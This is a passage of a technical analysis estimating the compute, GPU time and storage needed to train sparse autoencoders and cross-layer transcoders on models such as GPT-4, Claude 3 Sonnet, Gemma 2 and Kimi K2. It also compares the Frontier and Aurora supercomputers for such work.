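### How sparse kernels save up to a factor of six

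Of the six large matrix products in a dense training step, OpenAI's code computes only the first in full, because it can't know which latents have the highest scores until it has scored them all. A step goes as follows:

1. The encoder multiplies the activation by W₁ and gets a score for every latent. This takes 2 × d × M FLOP per token, the same as in the dense version.
2. TopK picks the k highest scores. The code now has a short list of k latents and their strengths, instead of a vector with 16 million entries that are nearly all zero.
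3. To rebuild the activation, the decoder fetches the k columns of W₂ that belong to the listed latents and adds them up, weighted by strength. This takes 2 × d × k FLOP.
4. In the backward pass, only those k columns need adjusting, because the others contributed nothing to the output.
5. The code works out how the loss depends on each latent's strength, again for the k listed latents only. A slight change in the score of any other latent would leave it off the list, so its gradient is zero.
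6. Only the k matching rows of W₁ need adjusting, for the same reason.
7. The gradient for the encoder's input offset needs only one multiplication by W₁ per batch, so it takes almost no compute.

Steps 3, 4 and 6 use a kernel that multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one. Step 5 uses a second kernel, which computes only selected entries of the product of two dense matrices.

At a width of 12,288, a full product takes 412 billion FLOP per token. A sparse product with k = 128, one of the settings OpenAI tried, takes 3.1 million (both figures are derived). The sparse products add so little that the total is almost exactly that of the encoder's forward pass. This is a sixth of the dense figure, or a fifth of the figure for dense code that already uses the shortcut in step 7.

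Sixfold is a theoretical limit. Gao and colleagues report that the encoder's forward pass did take up much of the compute in practice. They also write that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales. Sparse arithmetic alone could not explain a tenfold difference, but their comparison seems to cover all of their systems work, including splitting the model across GPUs, merging small operations to reduce memory traffic, and storing the decoder's weights in an order that makes single columns quick to fetch.

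To keep latents from dying, OpenAI added a term to the training loss that uses the most promising dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. This slightly increases the compute. Gao and colleagues put the overhead at about 10%. In a dictionary of 16 million latents, the extra arithmetic should be well under 1% (derived, assuming their usual choice of about d/2 dead latents), so the 10% probably refers to running time or to smaller dictionaries. Adding the full 10% would raise the upper estimate from 2.2 to 2.4 × 10²² FLOP.

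The encoder's forward pass is now the obvious place to save compute. Gao and colleagues suggest combining autoencoders with the mixture-of-experts design, so that the encoder would score each token against only part of the dictionary. They expect this to make much larger autoencoders possible.

### As a share of GPT-4's pretraining

A plot by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI shows the lowest reconstruction error they could reach with a given amount of compute, measured as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. To convert this to FLOP, we need an outside estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, puts it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware OpenAI used and how long training took, but rates the estimate as low precision.

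The last labeled mark on the plot's compute axis is 10⁻⁵ of GPT-4's pretraining compute, which would be 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP (derived). The 16-million-latent run took 0.05% to 0.1% of GPT-4's pretraining compute using the sparse figures, or 50 to 100 times the last labeled value, and 0.3% to 0.6% using the dense figures, or 300 to 600 times that value (all derived). The axis has a label at every second power of ten, so it presumably ends before 10⁻³. The finished run could fit beyond the last label if the axis counts sparse compute, but not if it counts dense compute. Gao and colleagues don't specify which it counts.

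The run probably doesn't lie on the fitted curve in either case. The curve gives the best result for each compute budget when researchers can choose the dictionary size. A given dictionary reaches the curve at some point in its training and then falls behind, because a larger dictionary would have used the additional compute better. OpenAI was training the 16-million-latent autoencoder toward convergence, well past that point. The plot may still include the early part of a run with this many latents, since the color scale for dictionary size goes up to at least 10 million. At the last labeled mark, such a run would have processed only about half a billion tokens (derived, for a width of 12,288 and sparse kernels).

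The curve's formula gives the error as 0.09 + 0.056 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁸⁴, where C is compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Always guessing the average activation would give an error of 1. The predicted error is 0.24 at the last labeled mark and 0.19 at the middle sparse estimate for the large run (both derived), so about 80 times the compute would reduce the error by only a fifth.

A hundred smaller runs at the last labeled mark would together take 2.1 × 10²² FLOP (derived), about as much as the final run took with sparse kernels. OpenAI hasn't published the number of runs behind its scaling laws, so the estimates here cover only the final run.

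When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The 10% figure measures how much the imperfect reconstruction damages the model, not how much compute was used to train the autoencoder. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the work, gives the same result as roughly ten times less compute and lists it among the limitations.

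### Running GPT-4 to get the activations

Extraction was a trivial part of the compute for Gemma Scope, but it may have taken as much as autoencoder training did for GPT-4. Extraction takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token and pretraining takes 6. OpenAI needed only the first five-sixths of the layers. The number of parameters cancels, and if T is the number of tokens for the autoencoder and D the number for pretraining,

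extraction ÷ pretraining = (5 ÷ 18) × (T ÷ D).

OpenAI hasn't published D. If it was between 5 and 15 trillion tokens, extraction took 0.07% to 0.2% of the pretraining compute, or 1.6 to 4.7 × 10²² FLOP (derived, using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4). Training with sparse kernels took 1.1 to 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, so extraction could well have taken more compute than training. This assumes that OpenAI ran GPT-4 over 40 billion different tokens. If it reused activations, as it did in some of its GPT-2 experiments, extraction took less.

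The contrast with Gemma Scope has two causes. First, OpenAI trained one large autoencoder on these activations, whereas DeepMind trained hundreds on the activations from each of its two main models. Second, sparse kernels reduce the compute needed for training but not for extracting activations.

OpenAI used passages of only 64 tokens, so comparing tokens within a passage takes negligible compute. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such short passages may not show GPT-4's most interesting behavior. Storing all the activations in a 16-bit format would take about 1 petabyte at the middle width (derived), a twentieth of what DeepMind stored for its first suite.

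### How Anthropic chose the length of its largest run

Anthropic described in some detail how it chose a training length, but did not publish the length itself. Templeton and colleagues needed to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a wider dictionary and a longer run, since doubling one means halving the other.

"Scaling Monosemanticity", the paper on the Claude 3 Sonnet runs, measured an autoencoder's quality by its training loss. It compared autoencoders with many combinations of dictionary size and training length to find which gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. The lowest loss fell roughly as a power law as compute grew. The best dictionary size and training length both rose as power laws, with dictionary size rising somewhat faster.

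Under Anthropic's result, a hundred times the compute would go into somewhat more than ten times as many latents and somewhat fewer than ten times as many training steps. If the two rose equally fast, each would grow tenfold. Templeton and colleagues warn that this split could change at larger budgets.

The best learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, fell as the compute budget rose. Anthropic extrapolated this trend to predict learning rates for the large runs, then tried a few values near each prediction. It used the scaling laws to set the number of steps for the 34-million-latent run. Anthropic describes its general approach as tuning the methods at a smaller scale before moving to Sonnet.

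Gao and colleagues call it "arguably unprincipled" to stop training an autoencoder at the compute-optimal point, where a given amount of compute yields the lowest loss. Stopping there makes sense for a language model because its predictions are the product. Researchers train an autoencoder for its latents, however, and reconstruction is only a means of learning them. A wider dictionary can also get a lower reconstruction error simply because it has more latents to choose from. Gao and colleagues would prefer to train for longer, to somewhere between the compute-optimal point and convergence.

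Templeton and colleagues partly anticipate this. They found that dictionaries with low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they have little confidence that their loss is the best measure. The disagreement affects the compute estimates, because a team that follows OpenAI's advice will use more tokens for a dictionary of the same size.

### What dead latents cost

A latent is dead if it has stopped responding to any input. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it didn't activate in a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted the same threshold. The shares of dead latents in the table are as reported, and the last two columns are derived.

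| Autoencoder | Dead latents | Live latents | Dense compute per live latent, compared with no dead ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.02 times |
| Sonnet, 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1.5 times |
| Sonnet, 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 2.9 times |
| GPT-4, 16 million | 7% | 15.6 million | 1.08 times |

Anthropic's largest dictionary ended up with fewer live latents than OpenAI's, although it started with twice as many. Going from 4 million to 34 million latents took eight times as much compute per training token but produced only 4.3 times as many live latents (derived).

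With dense arithmetic, a dead latent takes as much computation as a live one. Sparse kernels would skip most of this, but the encoder would still compute a score for the dead latent on every input. In Anthropic's setup, a dead latent also can't recover easily, because negative scores become zero and a latent that is always at zero gets no gradient to change its encoder weights.

Anthropic wasted at most 65% of the run's compute on dead latents, and that much only if all of them died near the start of training. The count comes from the end of training, and a latent that died late may have been useful before then, for instance by shaping what its neighbors learned. Some of the latents might not be dead, since one that represents a concept found once in 50 million tokens would usually be counted as dead.

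OpenAI's result suggests that most of the dead latents were avoidable. In tests on GPT-2, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die when they took no precautions. They credit most of the improvement to the extra loss term, which trains dead latents, and to starting each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights. Templeton and colleagues also expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

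### A range for the 34-million-latent run

To estimate the compute for Anthropic's largest autoencoder, we have to guess the width and the number of tokens. The widths in the table below range from 4,096, typical of a fairly small model, to GPT-3's 12,288.

Other runs give some idea of the number of tokens. Bricken and colleagues had used about 8 billion for Anthropic's one-layer model the year before. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used about 16 billion for a dictionary of 30 million latents on a later Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. OpenAI used 40 billion. The last row assumes 100 billion, in case Anthropic used more than any of these on the basis of its scaling laws. All the figures in the table are derived.

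| Assumed tokens | d = 4,096 (FLOP) | d = 8,192 (FLOP) | d = 12,288 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²² | 4.0 × 10²² |
| 16 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 5.3 × 10²² | 7.9 × 10²² |
| 40 billion | 6.6 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²³ | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| 100 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 4.9 × 10²³ |

I don't see a good reason to pick one cell as the best estimate. Knowing the number of tokens would narrow the range more than knowing the size of the model, because the number of tokens varies by a factor of 12.5 in the table and the width by only 3.

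These figures all assume dense computation, which I think is right for Anthropic. OpenAI published its sparse kernels two weeks after the Sonnet paper, and Ameisen and colleagues wrote ten months later that they still hadn't implemented them. If Anthropic's run was dense, it probably took more arithmetic than OpenAI's. With the same width and number of tokens, it would have taken 12 times as much, because it had twice the latents and needed six products instead of one (derived).

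If all three Sonnet autoencoders trained on the same number of tokens, the largest took 86% of their combined compute (derived), so the two smaller ones add little. The scaling-law experiments add an unknown amount.

Extraction was probably a small part of the compute for the largest run, the 34-million-latent autoencoder. Anthropic recorded activations halfway through the model, so extraction took about 1 FLOP per active parameter per token. Dense training of the autoencoder took 3.3 × 10¹² FLOP per token at a width of 8,192 (derived). Sonnet would need more than 3 trillion active parameters for extraction to match that training compute. For the 1-million-latent autoencoder alone, extraction would match training at about 100 billion active parameters (derived).

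At that width the largest autoencoder has 550 billion weights (derived), so Anthropic must have split it across many processors too. Anthropic says the models' size required heavy parallel computation, but doesn't say how many processors it used.

### Anthropic's estimates for cross-layer transcoders

Anthropic has published FLOP estimates for training one kind of sparse dictionary, the cross-layer transcoder, on two Gemma 2 models, but not on its own models. Ameisen and colleagues give the estimates in an appendix to help others reproduce their work. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder writes to its own layer and all later ones. The last column of the table is derived, and the others are from the appendix.

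| Gemma 2 model | Latents | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Estimated H100-hours | FLOP recalculated from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 | 4.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 | 7.3 × 10²¹ |

The hours are based on an assumed 50% utilization of an Nvidia H100 GPU. Either row implies a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (derived), which matches the H100's BF16 peak to within rounding, so Anthropic was assuming 16-bit arithmetic.

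We can also check the FLOP figures. If M is the total number of latents across all L layers, multiplying 12 × d × M × T by the multi-layer ratio of (L + 3) ÷ 4 gives

dense training = 3 × d × M × (L + 3) × T.

This is about 5% above Anthropic's estimate for both models. The close match shows that Anthropic counts compute much as we do, at 6 FLOP per weight per token with no adjustment for sparsity. This gives some support to using the same rule for the Sonnet runs.

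The transcoder for the 9B model would have about 400 billion weights, over 40 times as many as the model itself (derived). Training it on only 3 billion tokens would still take about a tenth of the compute of the entire first Gemma Scope. Training it on the 8 billion tokens that DeepMind used for most of its wider autoencoders would take 1.8 × 10²² FLOP (derived). Extraction would add less than 1% to Anthropic's figure, but storing the inputs and outputs of all 42 MLP blocks for 3 billion tokens would take 1.8 petabytes in 16-bit format (both derived).

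The assumed 50% utilization may be optimistic for a cross-layer transcoder. DeepMind reached about that level with ordinary autoencoders, but Ameisen and colleagues explain that cross-layer transcoders require much more communication between processors. Each processor holds a share of the latents and computes a partial prediction from them, and the processors add up these partial predictions before the backward pass. In a cross-layer transcoder, each processor contributes to the predictions for all layers, rather than for one layer as with separate transcoders. This multiplies the data it sends by the number of layers in the model, while the amount of arithmetic stays the same. At 25% utilization, the 9B run would take about 7,700 H100-hours (derived).

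Sparse kernels would help more here than with ordinary autoencoders, because most of the weights are in the decoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that they could reduce the FLOP count by a factor of up to half the number of layers, which is 13 for the 2B model and 21 for the 9B. That is roughly the reduction if the decoder's arithmetic took no compute. If the encoder's backward pass also ran only on active latents, the factor would be about three times larger (derived).

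JumpReLU makes it harder to save arithmetic by skipping inactive latents. A latent's threshold is a hard cutoff with no usable gradient, so training substitutes an approximate one, which gives some inactive latents a gradient too. Ameisen and colleagues think it plausible that the gradients for inactive latents don't matter, but they hadn't tried leaving them out. They also expect that with less arithmetic to do, the processors would more often wait for the network.

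Anthropic's transcoders were larger than the Gemma examples. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents across all layers. Anthropic hasn't published the model's width or number of layers, but the run would have taken 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, or 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 (both derived). Both figures are higher than most estimates for the largest Sonnet autoencoder, even though Haiku was the smallest model in Anthropic's range.

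Ameisen and colleagues consider the compute justified. For the same amount of training compute, their cross-layer transcoders did better than separate ones on some measures and about equally well on others, because they needed far fewer latents to reach the same quality. A team also trains the transcoder only once and can then use it to trace the model's computation on any number of prompts.

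## What have autoencoder runs on the largest open-weight models needed?

Outsiders can't record the activations of GPT-4 or Claude, so a study on a public supercomputer would have to use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The largest of these are mixture-of-experts models with more than a trillion parameters. They use only a small share of those parameters on each token, so extracting their activations takes far less arithmetic than it would if they used all of them.

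The best-documented run of this kind is by Goodfire, an interpretability company. Its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company extracted 3 billion activations in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model has about a trillion parameters, about 32 billion of which are active for each token.

### How Goodfire captured the activations

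Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source inference server. An inference server is a program that runs a language model on many requests at once and keeps the GPUs as busy as possible. To do this, it joins tokens from unrelated passages into one long batch and cuts long passages into chunks. A program that simply saved what came out would lose track of which activation belonged to which text. Goodfire's version works as follows:

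1. Eight GPUs share the model, each holding a slice of the weights. At the end of each layer they combine their partial results, so the complete residual stream is available there. Goodfire captured it at that point, which saved it from assembling the activations out of eight pieces.
2. The GPU copies the activations into a reserved part of its own memory and carries on with the forward pass.
3. A separate thread on the central processor waits for that copy to finish and then moves the data to main memory.
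4. Another thread splits the batch back into passages, labels each activation with its source and position, compresses the data and writes it to disk.

The text came from rollouts, which are model responses generated in advance. Extraction therefore only required running the model over existing text, which is much faster than generating text one token at a time. The figures below exclude the compute used to generate the rollouts.

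### What the run cost

Each node of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, and ten nodes finished the job in six hours, using about 480 GPU-hours (derived). Goodfire says a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

The extraction formula gives 2 × 32 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁹ = 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP (derived), assuming the server ran every layer. Each GPU therefore did about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Goodfire doesn't name the GPU. If it was Nvidia's H100 or H200, whose BF16 peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, utilization was about 11% (derived). On the newer B200 it would be about 5%.

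The true figure may be slightly higher, because the formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens within a passage. Reasoning transcripts can be long, and in passages of 10,000 tokens these comparisons would add about a fifth to the arithmetic and raise the 11% to about 13% (derived from the size of the model's attention heads). Goodfire hasn't published the speed of the unmodified server, so it's unclear how much of the inefficiency came from capturing activations and how much from running such a large model across eight GPUs.

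The activations came from a single layer and took up about 33 terabytes after compression. At the model's width of 7,168, that is 1.5 bytes per number (derived), as expected for 16-bit activations with light compression. Each node produced only about 0.2 gigabytes of uncompressed data per second. Capturing all 61 layers would have raised this to 12 gigabytes per second and the compressed total to 2 petabytes (all derived), so disks that easily kept up with the single-layer run might be too slow for all the layers.

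Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and used its latents to steer the model's reasoning during generation. The post doesn't give the number of latents or the training time. A single training pass over the data would have taken less arithmetic than extracting the activations if the autoencoder had fewer than about 740,000 latents (derived).

### Other large open models

Earlier, in 2025, Goodfire released two autoencoders for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. One was trained on a general set of reasoning problems and the other on mathematics. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* gives neither token counts nor hardware. The name of the download, Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, suggests layer 37 of 61. The highest latent number in the published examples is 24,186, so the general autoencoder has at least about 24,000 latents. R1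 has fewer total parameters than Kimi K2 Thinking but more active ones, about 37 billion, so extracting activations takes 16% more arithmetic per token (derived).

*Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (February 2025) used autoencoders on R1's activations to study how the model chooses among its experts, before Goodfire called its own autoencoders the first trained on R1. Goodfire's narrower claim, to have made the first public release, may still be right.

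Meta's Llama 3 models use every parameter to process each token, while the trillion-parameter Kimi model uses only some of its parameters. Extracting activations from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model therefore takes about twice as much arithmetic per token as extracting them from Kimi (derived). Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes the company's largest released Llama autoencoder, which takes activations from one intermediate layer as input.

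*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an academic study that included a similar model, used far less data. It trained autoencoders on ten models up to Llama 3.1 70B, generally using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Training took 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations, so each activation was used about 16 times. For the 70B model, extracting the activations and training on them took at most 10¹⁸ FLOP in total, or less than one H100-hour at 30% utilization (derived).

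Qwen's developers have released their own suite, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), with two autoencoders for every layer of seven models, or 544 in all (derived). The models are modest in size, and the largest has 35 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active. The Qwen Team trained the autoencoders on internal pretraining data but doesn't report how much data or what hardware it used. With dense arithmetic, the whole suite would take 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for each billion tokens per autoencoder. At DeepMind's usual 8 billion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, about the same as Gemma Scope with one sparsity setting (both derived).

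One individual has since covered all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model with much less compute. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* used 110 million tokens of code per autoencoder to choose features for training a small model that speeds up the large one. Extracting the activations and training the autoencoders densely would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 22 H100-hours at 30% utilization (derived).

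| Model | Active parameters | Layers covered | Latents per autoencoder | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 32 billion | 1 | Not stated | 3 billion |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 1 | At least 24,000 | Not stated |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 1 | 32,768 | 5 million, reused |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | 64 | 81,920 | Not stated |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 40 | 32,768 and 131,072 | Not stated |
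| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 64 | 40,960 | 110 million |

The token counts differ by a factor of 600, and model size explains little of the difference. Goodfire writes that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a smaller model, while a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking needs billions. But DeepMind used billions even for Gemma 2 2B. A team studying one type of text, or testing a claim about autoencoders in general, can use far fewer tokens than a team that wants a dictionary for everything the model represents.

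Even fewer papers report their hardware. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs to cover Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters at three sites per layer. Nvidia limited the H20's speed to comply with US export rules for China, and 14 of them have about the same peak BF16 throughput as two H100s (derived).

Activations from large models can also need filtering. The Qwen Team discarded extremely large activations, which in two of its models came mostly from the first token of a passage. Goodfire found unusually strong activations in R1 near the end of the stock phrase that begins the model's reasoning. Dropping the first token of each passage would miss those, so filtering by size is safer than filtering by position.

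No autoencoders seem to be public for the largest recent models, including Kimi K3. Moonshot released K3's weights in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, with roughly 104 billion active per token, according to the newsletter Latent Space (2026). Extracting activations from K3 would take more than three times as much arithmetic per token as from Kimi K2 Thinking (derived).

### Autoencoders on exascale machines

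There appears to be no published autoencoder run on Frontier, Aurora, or LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that uses the same AMD MI250X accelerators as Frontier.

Frontier, Aurora and LUMI have all run large language models. Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes a study in which Sajal Dash, Feiyi Wang, Prasanna Balaprakash and colleagues ran the first stages of training on Frontier to project how models of up to a trillion parameters would perform. Argonne National Laboratory's AuroraGPT project has trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Aurora, with computing time from INCITE. LUMI's *Scaling the pre-training of large language models of >100B parameters* covers training on thousands of its GPUs. Training a language model is harder than running one to extract activations, so the lack of autoencoder runs on these machines probably reflects who works on interpretability more than what the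 machines can do. A team would still have to adapt the software. For example, Goodfire's capture code synchronizes its copies with a feature of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would need the AMD or Intel equivalent.

Researchers at the national laboratories work with autoencoders, but on smaller models. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which has the exascale machine El Capitan, reports a method for models that handle both images and text. The method removes latents that are hard to interpret or steer with and adds new ones for concepts the user specifies. Rahman, Guha and Menon, in *Understanding LLM Behavior on HPC Data via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an autoencoder on one layer of Llama 3 8B to study how the model completes parallel code. Switching off a group of relevant latents cut the model's correct answers from 107 to 97, while switching off a random group cut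 them only to 106. Neither group of researchers names the computer it used, and neither would have needed a supercomputer.

### A study of all 61 layers

Suppose a team wants to study a model like Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 32 billion active parameters, a width of 7,168 and 61 layers. The team trains autoencoders with 2²⁰ (1,048,576) latents on 10 billion tokens, using one sparsity setting. The same calculation would apply to Kimi K2.5. According to its model card, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot built it by training K2's base model further on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes K2.5 as DeepSeek-like, and DeepSeek-R1 has the same width and number of layers.

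All the figures in the table are derived. The disk space is for uncompressed 16-bit activations. The last row is for dictionaries 16 times as wide as the activation, the ratio the Qwen Team used for most of its models.

| Plan | Extraction (FLOP) | Autoencoder training (FLOP) | Disk space |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 2²⁰ latents | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 9.0 × 10²⁰ | 143 terabytes |
| All 61 layers, 2²⁰ latents | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 5.5 × 10²² | 8.7 petabytes |
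| All 61 layers, 2²⁰ latents, ideal sparse kernels | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 9.2 × 10²¹ | 8.7 petabytes |
| All 61 layers, 114,688 latents | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 8.7 petabytes |

For one layer, extraction and training take similar amounts of arithmetic, with extraction at 42% of the total. Covering all 61 layers multiplies the training by 61 but leaves the extraction unchanged, so extraction falls to about 1%. The full study would take nearly as much compute as DeepMind's reported budget for the first Gemma Scope. Its autoencoders would have about 920 billion weights in total, almost as many as the language model (derived).

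Steps with equal FLOP counts can take different amounts of time. At the speed Goodfire reached, extracting 10 billion activations takes about 1,600 GPU-hours, while training one autoencoder takes about 840 H100-hours at 30% utilization (both derived). A team studying a single layer would therefore spend most of its GPU time on extraction, even though training involves more arithmetic. For all 61 layers, training takes about 51,000 H100-hours and extraction is 3% of the total (derived).

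That 3% depends on recording every layer in a single pass, which requires either the full 8.7 petabytes of disk space or enough GPUs to train all the autoencoders at once. *CLT-Forge* reports that storing activations as 8-bit numbers and compressing them shrinks them by up to a factor of 3.6. This would reduce the disk space to 2.4 petabytes at best (derived), but the 8-bit format introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

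A team could instead record ten layers at a time, train on them and delete the data before moving on. It would need only 1.4 petabytes of storage at once but would have to run the model over the text seven times, which would raise extraction to about 11,000 GPU-hours, or 18% of the total (derived). Recording each layer in its own pass would take up to 97,000 GPU-hours (derived), nearly twice as many as training all the autoencoders.

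## What can Frontier and Aurora deliver?

Frontier and Aurora have broadly similar speeds in FP64. In BF16, the most useful format for autoencoders, an Aurora node has a much higher theoretical peak speed, but the two machines score almost the same on the standard benchmark for low-precision arithmetic. The figures in this section are in TFLOP/s, PFLOP/s and EFLOP/s, which are 10¹², 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

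### One node of each machine

A Frontier node gets nearly all its speed from four AMD MI250X accelerators. CPUs do less than 1% of the machine's arithmetic, according to AMD's *Frontier Training Workshop* (2023).

The accelerators have two kinds of arithmetic unit: vector units, which apply one operation to a row of numbers, and matrix cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers together. Smith and James (2022), in *AMD Instinct™ MI200 Series Accelerator and Node Architectures*, list the MI250X's peak FP64 speed as 47.9 TFLOP/s on the vector units and 95.7 on the matrix cores. The matrix cores have the same peak in FP32 but reach 383 TFLOP/s in BF16. Moving a matrix program from FP64 to FP32 on Frontier therefore saves memory, but the program has to go down to 16 bits to gain peak speed.

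Sources differ on Frontier's accelerator speed and node count. *Frontier Architecture Overview* (Abraham, 2024) gives 53 TFLOP/s per accelerator for FP64, which would need a clock speed of about 1.88 GHz (derived) instead of the 1.7 GHz behind AMD's figure. It also gives 9,408 nodes, while OLCF's current user guide gives 9,856. The calculations below use AMD's lower rate and the user guide's node count.

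An Aurora node has six Intel Data Center GPU Max 1550 accelerators and two CPUs. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), which runs the machine, published measured speeds for a node in *Single node "GPU-Peak" benchmarks*, but chose not to compare them with nominal peaks because "theoretical values are full of assumptions".

The nominal peaks would overstate what the machines can deliver. *Aurora* (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPU that can do 32,768 FP64 operations per clock cycle at up to 1.6 GHz. According to ALCF's *Aurora Machine Overview*, only seven-eighths of the arithmetic engines are active, which leaves a peak of 46 TFLOP/s (derived). Allen and colleagues measured a median of 29.2 TFLOP/s in matrix multiplication. One likely reason for the gap is that the GPU lowers its clock speed to stay within its power limit.

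| Per node | Frontier (nominal) | Aurora (measured speeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 4 AMD MI250X | 6 Intel Max 1550 |
| FP64, vector units | 192 TFLOP/s | 187 TFLOP/s |
| FP64, matrix multiplication | 383 TFLOP/s | 179 TFLOP/s |
| FP32, matrix multiplication | 383 TFLOP/s | 258 TFLOP/s |
| BF16, matrix multiplication | 1,532 TFLOP/s | 2,645 TFLOP/s |
| GPU memory | 512 GB | 825 GB |
| GPU memory bandwidth | 12.8 TB/s | 12 TB/s |
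| Network bandwidth | 100 GB/s | 200 GB/s |

ALCF made its measurements with early software on a pre-production machine, and says it chose the matrix sizes that gave the best results. Allen and colleagues' median for a single GPU, multiplied by six, is about 2,520 TFLOP/s in BF16, 5% below ALCF's figure (derived). ALCF's BF16 figure already includes a loss from running the whole node at once. Each GPU has two halves, called tiles. One tile reached 273 TFLOP/s, but the node's twelve tiles together reached only 9.7 times that. In FP64, twelve tiles were 11.9 times as fast as one.

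Aurora also supports TF32, a format with the same range as FP32 and precision between that of FP32 and BF16. ALCF measured 1,311 TFLOP/s with TF32, five times the FP32 rate (derived). AMD's table has no TF32 entry for the MI250X.

### The whole machines and their storage

Multiplying the per-node figures by the number of nodes gives a nominal 15.1 EFLOP/s of BF16 arithmetic for Frontier (9,856 nodes) and 28.1 EFLOP/s at the measured rate for Aurora (10,624 nodes) (both derived). Total memory bandwidth is almost equal, at about 126 petabytes per second for Frontier and 127 for Aurora (both derived). Aurora has more GPU memory, with 8.8 petabytes to Frontier's 5.0 (both derived).

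Either machine can store the 8.7 petabytes of activations needed for the 61-layer study of a Kimi-sized model. Frontier's shared file system, Orion, holds 679 petabytes. Aurora's main storage system, DAOS, holds about 220 petabytes at the recommended level of redundancy and has a peak speed of 31 terabytes per second.

The limits on each project are much tighter. By default, OLCF gives each project 50 terabytes of shared work space on Orion and deletes files after 90 days. One layer of that study takes 143 terabytes, so a team would have to negotiate a larger quota before starting. Alternatively, it could use the 3.84 terabytes of drive space inside each node. The layer would fit on 38 nodes (derived), but the team would have to copy the data off before its job ended.

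### Arithmetic intensity and machine balance

A processor can reach its peak speed only if numbers arrive from memory fast enough. Whether they do depends on the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline model turns this into a speed limit:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth).

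In the roofline model, maximum speed rises with arithmetic intensity and then levels off. Berkeley Lab calls the point where it levels off the machine balance, which is peak FLOP/s divided by memory bandwidth. Below that intensity, memory bandwidth limits speed, and above it, peak FLOP/s does. The model is optimistic because, as Argonne's training course in extreme-scale computing teaches it (ATPESC, 2026), it assumes that data movement and computation overlap perfectly.

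The test that ALCF used to measure memory bandwidth does little arithmetic for the amount of data it moves. It reads two numbers, combines them with one multiplication and one addition, and writes the result. In FP64, that is 2 FLOP for 24 bytes, an arithmetic intensity of 0.083 FLOP per byte. A Frontier node could run this test at no more than 1.1 TFLOP/s, about 0.6% of its vector peak (derived).

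The second program multiplies two n × n BF16 matrices. It does 2n³ FLOP and moves at least 6n² bytes, so its intensity is n ÷ 3. With n = 4,096, that is 1,365 FLOP per byte (derived), far more than either machine needs.

The table gives the balance of each node in FLOP per byte. All the figures are derived from the node table above.

| Format | Frontier | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, vector units | 15 | 16 |
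| FP64, matrix multiplication | 30 | 15 |
| FP32, matrix multiplication | 30 | 22 |
| BF16, matrix multiplication | 120 | 220 |

Training slides from AMD (2022) give the MI250X a machine balance of about 16. That figure is for FP64 vector arithmetic, and the correct threshold for a BF16 program is 7.5 times as high (derived).

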